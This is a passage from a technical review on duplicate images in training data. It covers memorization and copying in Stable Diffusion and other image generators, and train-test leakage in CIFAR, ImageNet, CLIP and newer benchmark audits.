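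Shorter embeddings also reduce accuracy, even before rounding. Halving the length of SSCD's embeddings lowered its DISC2021 score by 5.7 points. In *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection*, shortening a small SSCD network's embeddings from 128 numbers to 64 lowered its score on another measure from 71.9 to 64.1. Training can recover some of the loss. A small network trained to imitate a larger one matched the 512-number SSCD while using 128-number embeddings.

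### Duplicates in LAION-2B

In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) searched for duplicates among about two billion captioned web images, the collection from which Stable Diffusion's training data came. A small network reduced each CLIP embedding to 128 numbers, and product quantization compressed those to between 4 and 16 bytes. The job took several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory.

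After such rounding, even the distance between a picture's embedding and its own stored code isn't zero, so a fixed cutoff on distance worked badly. The team instead compared the distance from picture x to its own code with the distance from x to the code of another picture, y. If y is an exact copy of x, their codes are identical, so the two distances are equal. The program made this comparison for x's nearest neighbours and counted a neighbour as a duplicate if the distances differed by less than 1%.

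Three versions of the search flagged 625, 640 and 682 million images, or 31% to 34% of the dataset. To check precision, the team compared the uncompressed embeddings of 100,000 randomly chosen flagged images, which confirmed 91% to 92% of them as duplicates. That leaves roughly 570 to 620 million duplicates, or about 30% of the dataset. The check relied on CLIP instead of human judgement, so it couldn't reveal cases where CLIP confuses two pictures.

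Recall is much less certain. Webster and colleagues searched the uncompressed embeddings exhaustively for another 10,000 images and found near-duplicates for about 9,000. They concluded that their method must miss some duplicates across the whole dataset. The compressed search flagged a far smaller share than 90%, so the sample contained unusually many duplicates, the cutoff was too loose, or the compressed search missed many.

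Most of the duplicates were easy to find. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, reports that about 500 million of them are identical files, which an ordinary file hash would have caught. The compute-intensive search therefore added perhaps 70 to 120 million images.

### Copies from Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures using their captions. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Different random starts normally give different pictures, so a model that keeps producing the same picture has probably memorized it.

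Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched for memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million pictures. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they treated the picture as probably memorized and compared it with the training image. They found 94 near-exact copies and identified another 15 or so close copies by eye.

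That is about one copy for every 3,700 captions. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The search covered only heavily duplicated images, so it couldn't measure how often the model memorizes rarer ones. The team also tried the 10,000 most unusual images and extracted none from Stable Diffusion. Imagen, a Google model with more parameters and a smaller training set, reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images it was tested on, and all three occurred only once in its training data.

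Nasr and colleagues also trained small models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs. They recovered 1,280 training images from about a million generated pictures. After removing 5,275 near-duplicates and retraining, they recovered 986, a drop of 23%. By comparison, Lee's team saw copying fall tenfold after deduplicating C4, a text dataset. Deduplication had a smaller effect on CIFAR-10 probably because the models train on the same small set many times, which repeats every image whether or not it has copies.

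Stable Diffusion 2 gave a first look at deduplication in a large image generator, because its developers had removed near-duplicates from the training data with a perceptual hash. Webster searched versions 1 and 2 for memorized images using a test that takes less computation, since a memorized image often appears after a single noise-removal step, when an ordinary one is still blurry. He started from the captions of the two million most duplicated images and confirmed the copies by comparing them with training images.

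Webster also counted what he calls template copies, which earlier tests had missed. Shops often publish one photograph of a room many times with a different carpet in each, and the model reproduces the room exactly and varies only the carpet. The table gives his counts.

| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies | Template copies | Copies of a different image than the caption's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
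| Stable Diffusion 1 | no | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | yes | 4 | 21 | 0 |

The paper's text says that Webster found no exact copies in version 2, which contradicts the table. Either way, few or no exact copies remained, while the number of template copies fell by about half. The images behind the template copies are like the genealogy pages and contract clauses in earlier sections. Each differs enough from the others that the hash doesn't flag it as a duplicate, but the part they share recurs many times. Webster also found template copies in DeepFloyd IF, another model with deduplicated training data, and in Midjourney's version 4, whose training data is secret.

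Copies also turn up in images made from ordinary users' prompts. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, generated images from 100,000 real users' prompts with version 2.1, which also trained on deduplicated data. They compared the results with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the total. About 1.2% of the generated images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image. Some of these were false matches between images with simple textures, but the team expects its search also missed copies. The rate is much higher than Nasr's partly because a similarity of 0.5 also covers partial copies, such as one object taken from a training image.

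### Exact removal compared with SSCD removal

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 differ in more than their data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of deduplication. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, came closer while preparing the data for Stable Diffusion 3. They trained two small models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one on data with only exact duplicates removed and the other on data with near-duplicates also removed using SSCD.

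To reduce the number of comparisons, the team grouped the SSCD embeddings into 16,000 clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. For a billion images in equal clusters, that reduces 5×10<sup>17</sup> comparisons to about 3×10<sup>13</sup>. Unlike random parts of a corpus, these clusters group similar pictures, so most copies are still compared. A pair near the border between two clusters can be split and missed. Within a cluster, the program deletes a picture only if it resembles one already kept, as FOLD does for text.

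The team then repeated Nasr's test on both models, again with 350,000 captions and 500 pictures per caption, but chose the most duplicated images by SSCD at a cutoff of 0.5. The model trained on the SSCD-deduplicated data produced about a fifth as many memorized pictures. The reduction was also large when the team set the required group size above or below ten near-identical pictures.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of how better duplicate detection affects an image generator, and the effect is large. But switching from exact matching to SSCD at a cutoff of 0.5 changes what counts as a duplicate, as well as the share of duplicates found. That cutoff is loose, since Somepalli's team required 0.7 to call two training images nearly identical. Esser and colleagues measured how much data several cutoffs would remove, but tested memorization only at 0.5. A stricter cutoff might have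 prevented most of the copying while deleting fewer images. The prompts also came from the most duplicated images, where deduplication helps most, so the reduction in copying is probably smaller for ordinary prompts.

### Captions and text embeddings

Duplicate images alone don't explain which pictures a model copies. Somepalli and colleagues used SSCD to find about 50 large clusters of near-identical images in part of LAION, each with at least 250 members, and gave the captions from each cluster to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model reproduced the picture only if the captions in the cluster were also similar, and usually made something new if they varied widely.

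Somepalli's team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of images, repeating some images with either the same caption or a new one each time. More repetition increased copying when the captions were identical, but made it slightly rarer when they varied. In a separate experiment that varied only the captions, memorization was lowest when every image had the same caption and highest when each had a specific description. The team compares captions to keys that retrieve stored images, and an image with twenty different keys is harder to retrieve with any one of them.

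These training runs used little data. Each ran for 100,000 steps of 16 images, so with 10,000 images the model trained on each one about 160 times. A web-scale generator trains on most images far less often, and captions could have a weaker effect there. However, the LAION cluster result agrees with these runs and came from a model trained at full scale.

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace some of the copying to how Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts. Its text encoder, part of CLIP, turns every prompt into 77 vectors. If a prompt is too short to fill all 77 places, the software repeats the end-of-prompt marker in the rest. CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of the whole sentence in that marker's vector, so the generator receives dozens of near-identical summaries of a short prompt.

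The two researchers collected 458 prompts for which the model reproduced one training image from ten different random starts. They changed the vectors and measured how similar the new picture was to the original output. The average SSCD similarity was 0.42 when they blanked out the vectors for the prompt's own words and 0.07 when they blanked out the filler vectors. Filling the empty places with exclamation marks instead reduced it to 0.14, with little loss of picture quality.

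Version 2.1 uses a different text encoder that doesn't repeat the end marker. Kim and No argue that this, and not deduplication, is the main reason version 2.1 makes almost no exact copies. The experiment by Esser's team casts doubt on that claim. Both of its models had the design of version 2.1, so the text encoder can't explain why one copied five times as much as the other. Kim and No also changed only the prompts of a finished model, which shows what triggers a stored picture but not why the model stored it. The new encoder and deduplication may both have reduced copying in version 2.1, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

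Factors other than duplication also affect memorization when users adapt a generator to their own pictures. According to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier work linked memorization to dataset size, duplication rate and model capacity. In LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, memorization also increased with the number of those parameters. Most of this research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, and Kim and No point out that newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX lack systematic studies.

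### Near-copies in the CIFAR test sets

Duplicates also affect image recognition benchmarks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, drawn from the same web collection. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, trained a small network on each training set and used its features to find the closest training image for every test image. One person inspected the pairs in order of distance, stopping after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

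They replaced every duplicated test image with a new one from the original collection and retrained six well-known network designs. The table gives the counts and the effect on errors, including those of ResNet-110.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a copy in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| ResNet-110 error on all original test images | 5.3% | 26.1% |
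| ResNet-110 error on images with a training copy | 0% | 2.9% |
| Average rise in error on the cleaned test set | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

Few of the copies were identical pixel for pixel, and none of those in CIFAR-10 were, so removing exact duplicates would hardly have helped. The ranking of the six designs stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and two swapped places on CIFAR-10. Research on these benchmarks had therefore mostly produced real improvements, even though the scores were too high.

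Removing the 891 CIFAR-100 test images with training copies would have raised ResNet-110's error by about 2.3 points. Replacing them raised it by 3.2 points, so part of the rise probably comes from the new images being somewhat harder than the rest of the test set. Barz and Denzler also mention an earlier estimate by another team that 8% of the CIFAR-10 test set are duplicates, more than twice their own figure.

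A similar cleaning of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, had less effect. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 6% of the test images, and the accuracy of four simple methods fell by at most about one percentage point.

### ImageNet, LAION and CLIP's scores

ImageNet, a larger benchmark of labelled photographs, also has near-duplicates between its training set and its validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 2.67% of the validation images have near-duplicates in the training set, but only 0.14% have them in LAION-400M. Ramos's team found matches in LAION-400M for about 4.6% of the validation images, over 30 times as many, because its cutoff also accepted photographs of the same object in different poses.

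Leaked images usually raise a model's score. Ramos and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M without ImageNet's labels. It correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet images that had a close match in LAION and 53.5% of the rest. Few images had a match, so excluding those lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points.

In ordinary ImageNet training, leaks can also lower the score. The team found 789 validation images that were nearly identical to a training image, but 778 of them had a different label in the training set. A standard network had learned the training labels, so it classified only 29% of those 778 correctly, compared with 80% of all validation images. It classified all 11 images with matching labels correctly.

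Comparing a model's accuracy on leaked images with its accuracy on the rest can also exaggerate the benefit of leakage, since a picture with many lookalikes online probably shows a typical object from a typical angle and is easy to recognize anyway. Mayilvahanan's team ran into the same problem with ImageNet-Sketch, a benchmark of drawings. CLIP recognized 69% of the sketches that had a near-copy in its training data but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

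Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested how much of CLIP's performance came from training images that resembled the test images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. They then retrained CLIP from scratch. The new models lost some accuracy on certain benchmarks but still performed well overall, and the researchers conclude that near-copies of test images can't explain most of CLIP's success. The deletions went far beyond near-duplicates, so the test would also have exposed a large effect from looser matches that a duplicate search misses.

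### Recent audits

Developers of newer datasets have started to check for test images, but don't always remove what they find. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 17 million images for models that answer questions about pictures, and compares every image with 66 benchmarks using SSCD at a cutoff of 0.95. The team studied the effect of removing the matches, but released the dataset with them included, because a match doesn't prove that a test item has leaked when the training data may ask a different question about the same picture. The high cutoff keeps false matches rare, but it must also miss many altered copies that the 0.5 cutoff used for Stable Diffusion 3 would catch.

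Other audits have found effects ranging from negligible to large. *MMATR-X* (2026) found 160 test images from a radar benchmark in its training data, without their labels. Removing them from the test lowered the score by 0.1 points. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined six datasets of pictures made from the bytes of malicious software. After cleaning, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and did not fall measurably on the two with little or none. Models classified 94% to 100% of the leaked pictures correctly. The labels of these pictures had leaked too, and variants of one malicious program often produce almost the same picture.

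Searching for similar images would not solve the problem of medical training and test data coming from the same hospitals. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared the training data of models that read microscope slides of tissue with four cancer benchmarks. Even where developers had apparently kept patients separate, the training and test slides often shared hospitals. The audit found traces of both patient and hospital overlap in the models' internal features, and inflated scores in several published models. Slides from one hospital can be stained and scanned in similar ways, so a model can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. To prevent this, developers have to split the data by institution.

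### How images differ from text

Some findings about text also hold for images. Image generators mostly copy pictures that have many near-duplicates in the training data, and deduplication reduces this copying but doesn't end it. Searching for whole-image duplicates misses shared templates, as Webster's carpet examples show. Benchmark scores rise most when the answers leak along with the test items, which explains why unlabelled copies of radar images had so little effect on scores.

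Varied copies seem to affect text and image models differently. In the mosaic memory experiments, a passage with a tenth of its tokens replaced still added about 60% as much memorization as an exact copy. In Somepalli's image experiments, copies with different captions added little or no memorization. The opening words of a text passage can retrieve the rest, but retrieving a picture takes a separate caption, so varying the captions weakens the link between caption and picture even if the pictures are identical. Image developers can therefore reduce copying by rewriting captions, without finding the duplicates first. This wouldn't protect against someone who searches for the picture without a prompt, as Nasr's team did with CIFAR-10.

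Duplicates also make membership inference harder to interpret. For text, the test became more accurate as the number of copies rose, but in Nasr's CIFAR-10 experiments, the images hardest to classify as training data were all duplicates. Each model trained on a random half of the set, so a model that missed one copy could still have trained on the other, and its response was the same whether or not the first copy was in its half.

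Experiments with the Hubble models measured how memorization of text varies with the number of copies, but the image studies have nothing as precise. Nasr's team planted pictures of random noise in CIFAR-10 training data and found that some reached the highest score on the team's memorization measure after only two copies. Noise looks like nothing else in the data, so this result probably overstates the risk for an ordinary photograph. Developers could measure that risk by planting new photographs in a web-scale training set, each with a random number of copies, some with one repeated caption and some with varied captions. They could then retrain on the same data after using SSCD to remove near-duplicates, separately at cutoffs of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5, to see how many planted copies each cutoff catches and how much memorization it prevents.
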